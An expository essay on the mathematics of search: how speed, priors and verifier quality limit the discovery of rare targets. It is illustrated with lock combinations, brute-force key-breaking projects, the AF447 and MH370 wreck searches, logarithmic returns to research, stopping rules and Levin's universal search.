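# How search speed and compute limit the discovery of rare solutions

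## What a search consists of and what speed changes

A search is an attempt to find something valuable when nobody knows where it is, such as a wreck on the sea floor, a molecule that works as a drug, a proof of a theorem, or a better way to train a computer program. Search theory is the mathematical study of such attempts. B. O. Koopman developed the general theory, and the U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) explains his work to sea-rescue planners. Computer scientists study the same problem in programs that search very large sets of candidates. Machines have made many of these searches thousands of times faster, which raises the question of how much more a faster search finds.

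### The parts of a search

Suppose a thief is trying to open a safe whose dial has 100 marks and whose combination has three numbers. The *search space* is the set of all candidates he could try, here 100 × 100 × 100, or one million settings. A *target* is a setting that opens the safe, and the *density* is the share of settings that do. One *trial* is dialing one setting, which takes some seconds. The *verifier* is the procedure that decides whether a candidate is a success. Here it is the bolt, which slides back immediately if the setting is correct and never otherwise. The thief's *prior* is the probabilities he assigns to the settings before he touches the dial. His *budget* is the time he has until somebody comes back.

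Real locks have fewer distinct combinations than the marks on their dials would allow. According to *Safecracking for the computer scientist* (Blaze, 2004), most locks accept a number that is off by about one mark either way, so a dial with 100 marks may have only 40 to 67 mechanically distinct positions. On most models, about a fifth of the dial also can't be used for the last number. That leaves between 51,200 and 242,406 distinct combinations. The example from here on is the loosest of these locks, with 51,200.

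*The Famine of Forte* (2016), a theoretical paper on search algorithms, defines a search problem more simply, as a space, a set of targets within it, and an outside source of information about the candidates. Since the targets are hidden, the searcher can learn where they are during the search only through that source, which may be noisy or even misleading. For the thief, the source is the bolt, which gives accurate information but very little of it. Some locks reveal more. Blaze describes how small imperfections let a skilled person infer a lock's internal state from the feel of the dial, so that a failed trial still yields a clue. Locks in the best commercial class must withstand an expert in this technique for at least twenty hours, and against such a lock the thief has little choice but to try the combinations one by one.

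In a *black-box search*, the searcher can learn about a problem only by submitting candidates and reading their scores. Doerr (2018), in *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics*, measures such a search by the number of candidates evaluated up to and including the first optimal one. This measure ignores the time spent choosing candidates between trials, which is reasonable only when the trials themselves take much longer.

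### The blind-search law

Take the least capable searcher first: a thief who picks every setting at random, keeps no notes and learns nothing from failure. Call p the chance that one trial succeeds. A trial then fails with chance 1 − p, and if the trials are independent, all n of them fail with chance (1 − p)^n. So the chance of at least one success within n trials is

1 − (1 − p)^n, which for small p is very close to 1 − e^(−pn).

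The thief needs m trials on average. He always spends one trial, and with probability 1 − p it fails and leaves him where he started, with m more trials to expect. So m = 1 + (1 − p)m, which gives m = 1/p.

Suppose p is one in a billion, and one searcher makes a million trials a day while another works a thousand times faster.

| | One million trials a day | One billion trials a day |
|---|---|---|
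| Expected wait | 1,000 days | 1 day |
| Time to an even chance of success | 693 days | 17 hours |
| Time to a 95% chance of success | 8.2 years | 3 days |
| Chance of success within one day | 0.1% | 63% |
| Chance of success within one year | 31% | practically 100% |

Every waiting time shrinks a thousandfold. In general, a k-fold speed-up cuts the expected wait k-fold, which is the first of two facts that most later arguments about search speed rely on. The chances in the last two rows do not grow in proportion to speed. The faster searcher is about 630 times likelier to succeed within a day, but only about three times likelier to succeed within a year, because the slower one already had a fair chance over a year and no probability can exceed one. A thousandfold speed-up can make discovery about a thousand times likelier only if the deadline is so short that the slow searcher would almost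 certainly have missed it.

The wait also has no memory. After 1,000 days without success the slower searcher should still expect another 1,000, since nothing about the next trial has changed. (This assumes that he knows p. If he doesn't, a long run of failures is evidence that the target is rarer than he thought.)

The same curve applies to searches at sea. The U.S. Coast Guard measures search effort as the width of the strip an observer can effectively sweep, times speed, times hours, and defines coverage as that effort divided by the size of the area. If a wandering track is treated as many short pieces that lie independently of one another, multiplying the chances that each piece misses gives the chance that the whole search misses. The chance of detecting an object in the area is then 1 − e^(−C), where C is the coverage and takes the place of pn. At a coverage of 0.5 the chance is 39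 per cent, at 1 it is 63 per cent, and at 2 it is 86 per cent. Doubling the sweep width raises the chance of detection exactly as much as doubling the speed.

Keeping track of what has been tried gives a searcher a limited advantage, which shrinks when the test is unreliable. A thief who crosses off each combination he tries is sure to finish within 51,200 trials and needs 25,600 on average, half as many as a thief who guesses blindly. At sea, a perfect sensor flown in evenly spaced parallel tracks is certain to find the object at a coverage of 1, while random wandering has a 63 per cent chance. In the U.S. Coast Guard's worked cases, a sensor that covers twice the width but detects only half of what it passes has a 75 per cent chance at the same coverage. One that covers four times the width but detects only a quarter has a 68 per cent chance, little better than random wandering.

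### How spaces outgrow speed

Suppose a candidate consists of b yes/no choices and only one of the 2^b possible candidates is a target. A blind search then takes 2^b trials on average. Each additional choice doubles that number, which cancels one doubling of speed. A thousandfold speed-up therefore lets a search handle only about ten more choices in the same time, and a millionfold speed-up about twenty.

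Encryption keys form search spaces of this kind, and public contests to break them are well documented. According to the distributed.net page *Project RC5*, the network used volunteers' idle computers to find a 56-bit key by brute force in 1997 after 250 days, and then took 1,757 days to find a 64-bit key. The eight extra bits made the space 256 times larger. Richard Clayton's Cambridge table of such searches gives the first an average speed of about 1.5 billion keys a second and puts the share of the space tried at 47 per cent. The network's announcement, *Distributed.net completes RC5-64 project* (2002), reports about 15.8 billion billion keys tested in the second search, or roughly 104 billion a second and 85 per cent of the space. The second search therefore ran about seventy times faster but took seven times as long. The growth in the space outpaced the gain in speed by a factor of about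 3.7, and bad luck in having to try a larger share of the space added a factor of a little under two.

At the peak speed of the 64-bit search, the volunteers would need about 550 years to test the whole 72-bit space, which they took on next. They began in December 2002 and had tested about 16 per cent of it by March 2026, mostly with graphics processors.

Each added letter lengthens a search more than an added bit does, because a letter has more possible values. *A numerical evaluation of the Finite Monkeys Theorem* (Woodcock and Falletta, 2024) estimates how likely monkeys typing at random are to produce Shakespeare. Each monkey hits one of 30 keys every second, and a text of L characters takes about 30^L keystrokes on average. A single chimpanzee has roughly a 5 per cent chance of typing "Bananas" in a working life of some thirty years, and all 200,000 living chimpanzees together would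 almost certainly type it. Their joint chance of typing a 23-character sentence is only about 2 in 10²⁰. By the blind-search law, multiplying the number of typists by 200,000 adds fewer than four letters to the text they can produce with the same chance in the same time.

Knowledge that settles one yes/no choice halves the search space, so it shortens the search as much as doubling the speed would. A hint that settles ten such choices shortens it as much as a machine about a thousand times faster.

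### Three ways to search more

People use "more search" for three different things, and the lock separates them well.

The simplest way to speed up a search is to make each trial faster. Blaze mentions commercial robotic dialers, in which a small computer controls a motor that turns the lock's dial. These can go through the combinations of most three-number locks overnight or over a weekend, but they cause considerable wear on the lock.

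Running more trials at once also shortens a search. In a blind search, this has the same effect as running trials faster. Woodcock and Falletta show that M independent typists divide the expected time by M. Extra searchers save calendar time but don't reduce the total number of trials or their total cost. Some searches don't allow simultaneous trials at all. For example, two thieves can't dial the same lock at once. Simultaneous trials also can't use each other's results, which doesn't affect a blind search but may make a search that learns from its results much less efficient. Doerr notes that, for most problems, searches that adapt to earlier results and searches that ignore them differ by large factors in the number of evaluations they need.

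The remaining way to shorten a search is to choose better trials. Blaze's *Safecracking at the NSA* discusses a declassified US National Security Agency paper on safe combinations, which estimated that government locks had 38,720 usable combinations. But people remember words better than numbers, and some turn a six-letter word into a combination using the letters on a telephone keypad, so that SECRET becomes 73-27-38. (Much of the paper is still secret, and Blaze inferred this part of the method from its title and the uncensored text.) The paper's lists of likely words have 586 entries in all. Blaze estimates that trying them all takes under two hours by hand and under two minutes with a mechanical dialer.

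The dialer makes each trial about sixty times faster, and the word list makes the space about sixty-six times smaller, so the two shorten the search by similar amounts. Their gains multiply when both are used. The dialer helps whatever the combination is, but the list helps only if the owner used a word. If the owner picked at random, the list has about a 1.5 per cent chance of containing the combination, and a thief who stops at the end of the list will probably miss it when a full search would have found it.

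### Clustered targets and uneven beliefs

Better choice needs some unevenness to exploit, and "uneven" has two meanings that are easy to run together.

Targets may cluster in the space. On the loose lock, about sixteen neighbouring marked settings open the safe because the mechanism tolerates small errors. Clustering does not change the density of targets, so it does not help a blind searcher. If the thief tries the roughly 800,000 marked settings in random order without repeats, he needs about 47,000 trials on average, whether the sixteen are side by side or scattered. If he knows that they sit together, he can move the dial two or three marks at a time and needs at most 25,600 trials, a gain of a little under twofold. Clustering helps far more when a near miss scores better than a wild one, because each trial then indicates where to try next. In what researchers call a *needle problem*,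 every wrong candidate scores the same, so trials give no such guidance.

A searcher may also believe that some places are more likely than others to hold the solution. The word list is based on what the thief knows about owners, since nothing in the lock's mechanism makes 73-27-38 more likely than its neighbours. Two thieves with different knowledge can therefore have different priors for the same lock. Uneven beliefs raise the problem of how to divide effort between likely and unlikely places, and they can be wrong.

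The U.S. Coast Guard's basic formula calculates a search's chance of success by multiplying the chance that the object is in the area searched by the chance of detecting it if it is there. If planners give an area a 75 per cent chance of containing a life raft, one pass with a 60 per cent chance of detection has a 45 per cent chance of success. A second pass with a 70 per cent chance of detection raises the total to 66 per cent. Faster aircraft and more of them can push the total toward 75 per cent but no further, because speed improves only the chance of detection, and there is a 25 per cent chance that the raft is outside the area.

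### Finding the part that limits a search

If the thief has eight hours and each trial takes twelve seconds, about the pace implied by Blaze's two hours, he can try 2,400 of the 51,200 combinations and has just under a 5 per cent chance of opening the lock. Working ten times faster would raise his chance to 47 per cent. A dialer that makes five trials a second would cover the whole space in under three hours, so one ten times faster would let him finish sooner but wouldn't improve his chance. If the lock had a fourth number with 40 distinct positions, the same dialer would cover only 7 per cent of the space in eight hours. More speed would then raise his chance again, and so would any hint about the fourth number.

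A faulty verifier can also delay a search. *Distributed.net completes RC5-64 project* reports that the computer that found the 64-bit key submitted it on 14 July 2002, but nobody noticed until 12 August because scripts on the network's server were broken. More computers would not have shortened this four-week delay.

Whether more search helps therefore has no general answer. For a given search, though, we can work out which part would most increase the chance of success within the budget if it were improved tenfold and the rest stayed the same. The parts are the speed of trials, the number of searchers, the prior, the clues from failure, and the test.

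## Dividing effort when some places are likelier than others

A searcher who thinks some places are likelier than others has to decide how much effort to spend in each. It makes sense to start in the likeliest place, but each hour of failed search there makes the next hour less likely to succeed, so at some point the searcher should spend some effort elsewhere. During the Second World War, the US Navy's Anti-Submarine Warfare Operations Research Group needed an exact answer so that it could search efficiently for hostile submarines, and Koopman wrote up the results in 1946. Engler (1970) retraces Koopman's derivation and the work that followed it in *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory*.

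### Koopman's rule

Divide the sea into cells of equal size. Let p_i be the prior probability that the target is in cell i, and z_i the effort spent there, in units such that one unit sweeps an area equal to the cell. By the blind-search law, a searcher who spends z_i in the right cell has a chance of 1 − e^(−z_i) of finding the target. This is the *detection function*, the chance of finding a target that is present as a function of the effort spent there. The whole search succeeds with probability

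p_1(1 − e^(−z_1)) + p_2(1 − e^(−z_2)) + … ,

and the problem is to make this sum as large as possible when the total effort Z is fixed.

The solution comes from asking what a little more effort would add. Once a cell has received z_i units, each further sliver of effort there raises the chance of success at the rate p_i e^(−z_i). This rate of return starts at p_i and falls as effort accumulates. If two cells are receiving effort and their rates differ, the searcher can do better by moving some effort from the lower to the higher. In the best plan no such move is left, so all the cells that receive effort end at one common rate, λ, and the cells that receive none have a p_i no higher than λ. Setting p_i e^(−z_i) equal to λ and solving for z_i gives

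z_i = ln(p_i/λ) if p_i is greater than λ, and z_i = 0 otherwise.

The budget Z determines λ. The searcher starts with λ at the highest p_i, where the formula assigns no effort to any cell, and lowers it until the efforts add up to Z. Engler obtains the same threshold from the Kuhn–Tucker conditions, a standard test for the best choice under constraints, and notes that any plan that meets them is optimal for this problem.

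Because of the logarithm, if two cells both receive effort and one is twice as likely as the other, the likelier cell gets 0.69 units more, whatever the budget. Effort is therefore not proportional to probability. If the cells differ in size, the comparison should use probability per square kilometre. A region of 100 square kilometres with a 40 per cent chance of holding the target should get effort before a region of 600 square kilometres with a 60 per cent chance, because each square kilometre of the smaller region is four times as likely to hold it.

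### What a prior is worth

Take two equal cells with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The second cell should receive no effort until the first has received ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39 units. A searcher with only one unit should therefore put all of it into the first cell, which gives a chance of success of 0.8 × (1 − e^(−1)), or 0.51. A searcher who ignores the prior and splits the unit evenly has a chance of 0.39, and would need 1.41 units to reach 0.51. Using the prior in this search therefore has the same effect as searching 1.41 times faster.

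| Total effort | Chance with the best plan | Chance with an even split | Speed-up the prior is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 units | 0.08 | 0.05 | 1.58 |
| 1 unit | 0.51 | 0.39 | 1.41 |
| 2 units | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.22 |
| 5 units | 0.93 | 0.92 | 1.09 |

The gain is largest for short searches and fades for long ones. Once both cells receive effort, the even split always needs 0.45 more units than the best plan to reach the same chance of success, which matters a good deal in a search of two units and hardly at all in a search of fifty.

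A sharper prior over more cells saves far more effort. Suppose there are 1,000 cells, and ten of them share 90 per cent of the probability while the other 990 share the remaining 10 per cent. With ten units of effort, the best plan puts one unit into each of the ten favoured cells and succeeds with probability 0.57. Spreading the ten units evenly over all 1,000 cells succeeds with probability 0.01. An even spread would need about 840 units to match the best plan, so using the prior is equivalent to searching 84 times faster.

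People planning a search at sea often describe their beliefs about where the target is by a bell-shaped probability distribution centred on a best guess, with the same spread σ in every direction. Hong (2022), in *On several properties of uniformly optimal search plans*, gives the formulas for this case. If the searcher can sweep a total area S, let h be the square root of S/(πσ²). The best plan searches a disc around the best guess, most heavily at the centre, and the radius of the disc grows with the effort. The chance of success is 1 − (1 + h)e^(−h). This is 26 per cent for a swept area of πσ², 59 per cent for four times that area, and 91 per cent for sixteen times.

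Since the formula depends on S and σ only through S/σ², a clue that halves the spread improves the chance of success as much as searching four times faster. In its guide, the U.S. Coast Guard warns that uncertainty about the position of people adrift can grow rapidly with time. If σ doubles before the aircraft arrive, they must sweep four times the area for the same chance of finding them. The Coast Guard therefore tells coordinators to keep investigating as well as searching, from the first alert until the rescue.

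### After a failed search

When a search of one cell fails, the target becomes less likely to be there and more likely to be in each of the other cells. If the cell had probability p of containing the target, and the search had probability q of finding a target that was there, then by Bayes' theorem the cell's new probability is p(1 − q)/(1 − pq), and every other cell's probability is multiplied by 1/(1 − pq).

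In the example with two cells, one unit of fruitless effort in the first cell lowers its probability from 0.80 to 0.60 and raises the second cell's from 0.20 to 0.40, so the first cell is still the better place to search. After 1.39 units both probabilities are 0.50, and a searcher following Koopman's rule starts on the second cell. From then on he divides his effort equally, and the probabilities stay equal. The same thing happens with the bell-shaped prior. Hong shows that if the target has not been found, its probability is uniform across the area searched so far, and the next effort should cover that area evenly while also extending its edge.

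According to Engler, Koopman had already shown that a searcher who revises his map after each failure does no better than one who fixes the whole plan in advance. If a search fails and the searcher divides his additional effort in the best way given that failure, the total effort in each cell is the same as if he had planned for the larger budget from the start. The original plan can allow for failure because the search continues only if it has failed so far. Revising the map helps when evidence arrives that the planner could not foresee, such as floating wreckage or a corrected radar track.

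### Plans that are best at every moment

A plan that is ideal for 100 hours of searching might be a poor one for somebody who has to stop after 50. Search theorists call a plan *uniformly optimal* if it gives the highest possible chance of success by every point in the search. Hong writes that such a plan makes the search more likely to end early and save money, and that if a sponsor cuts the budget halfway, the searcher has still made the best use of what he spent.

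Koopman's rule yields such a plan. As the budget grows, λ falls and the effort assigned to each cell never decreases, so the best plan for two units continues the best plan for one. This depends on diminishing returns. *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (Hong, 2025) restates the conditions that the search theorist Lawrence Stone published in the 1970s. For separate cells, a uniformly optimal plan exists if the detection function starts at zero, rises continuously, and never adds more for a later unit of effort than for an earlier one.

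Without diminishing returns, there may be no single plan that is best for every budget. Suppose a driller believes that oil is at site A with probability 0.6 or at site B with probability 0.4. Finding oil at A would take two units of drilling, and finding it at B would take one. With a budget of one unit, he should drill at B. With two, he should spend both at A. No single schedule is best for both budgets, because spending the first unit at B leaves only one for A.

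In *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, Jacques de Guenin (1961), who worked for the oil company Esso Standard in Paris, considered the exponential detection function fairly realistic for many military searches but a poor fit elsewhere. He derived a condition for the best plan that makes no assumption about the form of the detection function. The principle of equal returns still applies, but the rate of return in each place is now its probability times the current slope of its own detection function. If returns can increase, as in the driller's case, equal rates no longer guarantee the best plan.

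Different detection functions in different places also change where to begin. If the two cells again have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, but the second is shallow water where each unit of effort is ten times as effective, the search should start in the second cell, even though the target is less likely to be there. After only 0.09 units of effort, the searcher has a 60 per cent chance of having found the target if it was in the shallows, and should then divide further effort between the two cells.

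### When the prior is wrong

These plans are best only according to the searcher's own probabilities. Suppose planners assign 0.8 to the favoured cell, but over many searches the target is there only 20 per cent of the time. Putting one unit into that cell then succeeds with probability 0.13, while splitting it evenly succeeds with probability 0.39. Concentrating the unit beats splitting it as long as the favoured cell holds the target more than 62 per cent of the time, so planners who say 0.8 can be somewhat overconfident and still do better by concentrating.

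In a single search, a misplaced prior mostly causes delay. A searcher with odds of 4 to 1 on the wrong cell spends 1.39 units of effort there before he looks in the right one. At 99 to 1 he spends 4.6 units, and at 9,999 to 1 he spends 9.2. The delay grows only with the logarithm of the odds, but it also grows in proportion to the number of wrong cells. In the example with 1,000 cells, he spends 68 units on the ten favoured cells before he searches any other. Giving a cell a probability of exactly zero is far worse, because he will then never search it, however large his budget.

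Hong's 2025 paper distinguishes between *subjective* and *true* detection probability. The subjective probability averages over all the places where the planner thinks the target might be. The true probability is the chance of finding the target where it actually is, given the effort spent there. Suppose the planner has two units of effort to divide between two cells, which have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 of containing the target. The subjective detection probability is 0.71. The true one is 0.82 if the target is in the first cell and 0.26 if it is in the second, but the planner doesn't know which applies.

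The paper proves that for almost any prior there is another prior whose own best plan has a higher true probability of detection at every moment. The theorem assumes a stationary target inside the area the prior covers, a cost proportional to effort, a known detection function with strictly diminishing returns, and, if the search is over separate cells, a plan that doesn't already put all its effort into the right one. This undermines the standard method less than it may seem to, because the better prior just gives more weight to the target's actual location, and a searcher could recognise it only by already knowing roughly where the target is.

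Hong (2026), in the preprint *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability of a uniformly optimal search plan*, concedes that the plan with the highest true probability of detection puts all the effort on the target's actual position, so nobody can construct it without knowing the answer. One example in the preprint shows how hard it is to judge a plan by a single result. A planner who believes the target is in the first of two cells with probability 2/3 compares the best plan for that belief with a bolder one, the best plan for a probability of 0.8. With two units of effort, the bolder plan has a lower subjective probability of detection, 0.63 against 0.65. Its true probability is higher if the target is in the first cell, 0.82 against 0.74, but lower if the target is in the second, 0.26 against 0.48.

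Enough search effort can make up for a poor prior. Hong proves that the true detection probability of a uniformly optimal plan approaches one as effort grows without limit, provided that the prior covers the target's location and that enough effort there would make detection certain. If the target lies outside the area covered by the prior, the true probability is zero for as long as the searcher stays inside that area.

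### Two aircraft lost at sea

Search planners usually build a prior from several hypotheses about what happened. In 1968 the team looking for the American submarine Scorpion asked experienced submarine commanders what might have sunk it, gave each square of the chart a probability under each hypothesis, and combined the results into one map. Underwater microphones that had picked up sounds of the sinking helped narrow the region. That October the research ship Mizar found the hull about 740 kilometres southwest of the Azores, under more than 3,000 metres of water.

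Air France Flight 447 disappeared over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. Investigators concluded that it must have come down within 40 nautical miles of its last reported position, a circle of about 17,000 square kilometres. Ships spent about a month listening for the acoustic beacons attached to the two flight recorders and heard nothing. Sonar searches that summer and in the spring of 2010 also failed. The French accident investigators then asked Lawrence Stone and colleagues to draw up a probability map that took account of all the evidence, including the failed searches. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (2014) describes this work. The next search began near the centre of the circle and found the wreck in April 2011, after about a week of underwater searching.

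The wreck lay in an area that the listening ships had already covered. The ships heard nothing, but how strongly that counted against the area depended on how likely the beacons were to be working. Suppose an area has a 50 per cent chance of holding the wreck, and a passing ship has a 90 per cent chance of hearing a working beacon. If the planners are sure that the beacons work, hearing nothing cuts the area's probability to 9 per cent. If they think there is an even chance that both beacons are dead, the probability falls only to 35 per cent, and if they know that both are dead, it stays at 50. Stone and colleagues drew a second map assuming that both beacons had failed, and the wreck was in the high-probability part of it. The serious error in this search was therefore that planners overestimated the detection function and treated an area as largely searched when it wasn't.

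Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 vanished on 8 March 2014 with 239 people aboard, and nobody has found the main wreck. Hong cites it as a case where bad information led the first search model to leave out the aircraft's true location. Satellite data later showed that the plane had turned south towards the far end of the Indian Ocean and placed it somewhere along a great arc, which narrowed the search much less than a circle around a last known position would have. Malaysia, China and Australia searched about 120,000 square kilometres, seven times the area of the Air France circle, before stopping in January 2017 (ABC Color, *Familias de desaparecidos en el vuelo MH370 dicen que la búsqueda se reanudará el domingo*, 2026).

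According to Antena 3's *Acum 12 ani, avionul MH370 a dispărut fără urmă*, the autonomous vehicle used in the first search for MH370 could not go below about 4,000 metres, although parts of the area were much deeper. In 2018 the company Ocean Infinity searched with eight vehicles that could reach about 6,000 metres, but it also found nothing. More than 50 pieces of debris thought to be from the aircraft have washed up around the Indian Ocean, and oceanographers at the University of Western Australia used this evidence and the currents to narrow the likely crash site to a band between 28.3 and 33.2 degrees south.

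Ocean Infinity's latest search covers a new site of 15,000 square kilometres. In 28 days of work between March 2025 and January 2026 it surveyed about 7,571 of them without finding the wreck, as KIOS's *12 years on, renewed hunt for missing Malaysia Airlines flight comes up empty* (2026) reports. That is about 270 square kilometres a day, a pace at which the whole of the first search would have taken some 15 months instead of nearly three years. (The comparison flatters the newer equipment a little, since the first search also had to map an almost unknown sea floor and sit out storms.)

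Malaysia has since extended the contract to 30 June 2027 so that the company can finish the remaining 7,429 square kilometres. It will pay $70 million if the company finds the wreck and nothing otherwise, according to ABC News' *Malaysia extends search for MH370 for another year, keeping families’ hopes alive* (2026). Gartland (2026) reported on 4 December, in *Ocean Infinity’s search for MH370 due to resume on December 6*, that the company's ship was nearing the area. At the earlier pace, the rest of the area would take about four more weeks of work.

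The implications of the failure so far for those weeks depend on the prior. Suppose planners gave the new site a 50 per cent chance of holding the wreck, spread evenly, and the sonar detects 90 per cent of what it passes over. After a search of half the site finds nothing, the chance that the wreck is anywhere in the site falls from 50 to 35 per cent, while the chance that it is in the unsearched half rises from 25 to 32 per cent. Finishing the site would then have a 29 per cent chance of finding the wreck.

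## Returns to more search when the difficulty is unknown

The MH370 planners know the size of their search area and roughly how well their sonar works, so they can estimate how much another week of searching would improve their chance of finding the plane. Someone looking for a proof or a new drug usually can't make that kind of estimate. If solutions could be one in a million candidates or one in a billion billion, the searcher can't tell whether the work will take a day or longer than a lifetime, or how much a faster search would help.

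### The logarithmic rule

Owen Cotton-Barratt, in an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, treats the difficulty of a problem as one unknown number, the amount of resources that will solve it. His examples include an economical fusion reactor and the Goldbach conjecture, an old unproved claim about prime numbers. For such problems we don't know even the order of magnitude. He makes this roughly precise with a condition: no range from X to 10X holds more than 30 per cent of the probability. A convenient approximation is then to treat every factor of ten within some plausible range as equally likely. If the range runs from x to y, the chance of success by the time the searcher has spent z is

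log(z/x) / log(y/x).

Suppose the number of trials needed lies between 10⁶ and 10¹⁸ and is equally likely to fall in each of the twelve factors of ten. Each tenfold increase in search then adds 8.3 percentage points to the chance of success, and each doubling adds about 2.5. A searcher who makes a million trials a day has a 25 per cent chance of succeeding within 1,000 days. Working a thousand times faster raises that to 50 per cent, and another thousandfold increase raises it to 75 per cent. If he knew instead that one trial in a billion succeeds, the first speed-up would raise his chance from 63 per cent to near certainty, and the second would add practically nothing.

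The rule assumes ignorance of the difficulty, so it misleads anyone who knows more. For example, the safecracker knows that one of 51,200 combinations opens the lock. If he crosses off his failures, doubling his trials from 12,800 to 25,600 adds 25 percentage points to his chance of success, and the next doubling adds 50. Cotton-Barratt gives other examples. If a project includes a routine part that is sure to take 1,000 units, the chance of finishing with less is zero, however uncertain the rest is. If a slow but reliable method takes 100,000 units, much of the probability is concentrated at that figure. And nobody should expect another $100 to solve fusion today, because we can see that the solution isn't that close.

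The same arithmetic can apply to a whole field of research. In a companion essay, Cotton-Barratt assumes that a field has about as many problems at each order of magnitude of difficulty, and that the harder ones are no more valuable. Solving all the problems at one level then takes about ten times the resources needed for the level below and yields the same benefit. The field's actual returns are therefore logarithmic, as well as its expected returns. If resources grow exponentially, results arrive at a steady rate. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of new drug approvals in the United States, which came at a roughly constant pace while research spending grew exponentially. This is consistent with the rule but doesn't confirm it, since drug development may have slowed for other reasons. He also expects the rule to fail at the beginning of a field, when returns may be higher, and near its end,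 when they may be lower.

### What failures teach

A searcher who doesn't know p should lower his estimate of it after each failure, and his prior determines by how much. Suppose that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start. The chance that n trials all fail is the average of (1 − p)^n over those values, which is 1/(n + 1). The chance that n + 1 trials all fail is likewise 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of one more failure after n failures, (n + 1)/(n + 2), so the chance that the next trial succeeds is

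1/(n + 2).

If all success rates are considered equally likely before the search begins, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1 per cent after 98 failures and 0.1 per cent after 998. A searcher who has failed n times needs n + 1 further trials for an even chance of success.

A uniform prior on p is very optimistic, although it looks neutral, because it assigns only a one-in-a-million probability to p being below one in a million. After a million failures, a searcher with this prior still estimates a 50 per cent chance of succeeding in the next million tries. A searcher who uses the logarithmic rule from 10⁶ to 10¹⁸ estimates 2.5 per cent. Both have seen the same failures, so the twentyfold difference comes entirely from their priors.

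Under the logarithmic rule, failures can even raise the estimated chance that the next tenfold increase in search will succeed. After 10¹² failed trials, only six tenfold increases remain before 10¹⁸, so the next one has a 17 per cent chance of success instead of 8.3 per cent. This assumes that 10¹⁸ trials are certain to be enough. If the searcher began with even odds that no target exists, the same failures lower the probability that one exists from one half to one third, and the next tenfold increase has only a 5.6 per cent chance of success.

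Cotton-Barratt also considers a Pareto distribution, which sets no upper limit on difficulty. After z units of failed effort, the next unit has a chance of α/z of succeeding, where α is a constant. Every doubling of effort therefore has the same chance of success, given that all earlier effort failed. The chance per doubling is one half when α is 1, as under the uniform prior, and close to the 2.5 per cent of the logarithmic rule when α is near 0.04. He suggests estimating α from a broad class of solved problems. Such a sample leaves out unsolved problems, which would make the estimate too optimistic.

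### Deciding when to stop

With a known p and no time limit, a searcher should either continue until he succeeds or never begin. If the target is worth V times the cost of one trial, each trial is worth making when pV is greater than one, and failures don't change that. If p is unknown, each failure lowers his estimate of it, which gives him a reason to stop. Under the uniform prior, the next trial after n failures is worth making as long as n + 2 is less than V, so if V is a billion, he should give up after about a billion failures.

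Under the logarithmic rule he should give up sooner. After z failures, the next trial has a 1/(z ln(y/z)) chance of succeeding, where ln is the natural logarithm. If y is 10¹⁸ and the target is worth a billion trials, he should stop after about 42 million failures. At the outset he had a 13.5 per cent chance of succeeding by then. Giving up is correct even though the target probably exists, because it may be so rare that finding it would take far more trials than it is worth.

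When to stop searching for several targets also depends on how many there are. *A Poisson Fishing Model* (Ferguson, 1994) treats this as a fishing problem and notes that the same mathematics applies to proofreading and finding software bugs. Suppose an angler catches each remaining fish at a rate of 0.1 an hour, and an hour of his time is worth two fish. Fishing is worthwhile as long as more than 20 fish remain, because he then expects to catch more than two an hour. If he knows the lake began with 100 fish, he should stop after the eightieth catch, however long that takes.

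Now suppose he knows only that such lakes hold 100 fish on average, and that the actual number follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for events that occur independently of one another. Ferguson shows that the angler should then stop at a fixed time, 16 hours with these numbers, however many fish he has caught, because the number left doesn't depend on the number caught.

If the fisherman is unsure even of the average number of fish, a good catch is a reason to stay. Suppose his prior for the average is exponential with a mean of 100. After 16 hours, he should expect to catch about one more fish for every four he has already caught. If he has caught 160, he can expect about 40 more and should continue, but if he has caught 40, he can expect only about 10 more. Early success would be a reason to stop if he knew the total, but in most scientific searches the average is also uncertain,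 so early success is a reason to continue.

### Searching through all programs

In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin described a method that searches for the solution to a problem without any knowledge of how hard it is. It needs only a quick way to check an answer. The method runs every possible computer program, and each additional bit in a program's length halves its share of the time. (The programs are written so that none is the beginning of another, which keeps the shares from adding up to more than one.)

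In practice the search proceeds in rounds. In round k, every program of length l runs for 2^(k − l) steps, and the search checks any answer the program produces. If no answer is correct, the next round starts the programs again with twice the time. If some program of length l can solve the problem and check its answer in t steps, the search finds a solution after at most about 4 × 2^l × t steps, not counting the overhead of switching between programs.

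Levin's search is slower than the best program for the problem by a factor that depends on the length of that program and not on the size of the problem. Theorists therefore call it optimal, since their notation leaves out constant factors. But the factor is 2^l for a program of l bits, and for a program of 100 bits, about twelve characters of text, it is 1.3 × 10³⁰. A machine that performs a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years to reach that program's first step.

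Doubling the compute lets the search reach programs one bit longer with the same running time. If the shortest successful program is equally likely to have any length from 20 to 60 bits, each doubling adds 2.5 percentage points to the chance of success. This is the logarithmic rule again, with the number of possible programs ranging from 2²⁰ (about 10⁶) to 2⁶⁰ (about 10¹⁸). A programming language that makes the solution shorter helps in the same way as a hint that settles some of the bits, by leaving fewer bits to search.

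### Several rare steps in a row

More speed can also bring returns that increase. Suppose that success takes several rare steps one after another, and that the searcher keeps each step once he has made it. If each of n steps occurs at a low constant rate, the chance of finishing all of them by an early time t is approximately

(the product of the n rates) × t^n / n!.

With three hard steps, the chance of success grows as t³, where t is the search time, so doubling the search speed multiplies the chance by eight. The physicist Brandon Carter introduced this hard-steps model in 1983 to reason about the evolution of intelligent life, and the economist Robin Hanson developed it further.

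In the table below, each step takes 100 days on average at the original speed, and the searcher has ten days.

| Speed | Chance of completing one step | Chance of completing three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.5% | 0.015% |
| 2 times faster | 18% | 0.11% |
| 10 times faster | 63% | 8.0% |
| 100 times faster | practically 100% | 99.7% |

The first doubling of speed multiplies the chance of finishing three steps by 7.4, and the factor would be closer to eight with a shorter deadline. A tenfold speed-up multiplies the chance by more than 500. These gains end once the searcher is fast enough to finish in most cases. Without a deadline, a tenfold speed-up shortens the expected wait tenfold, as it does for a single step.

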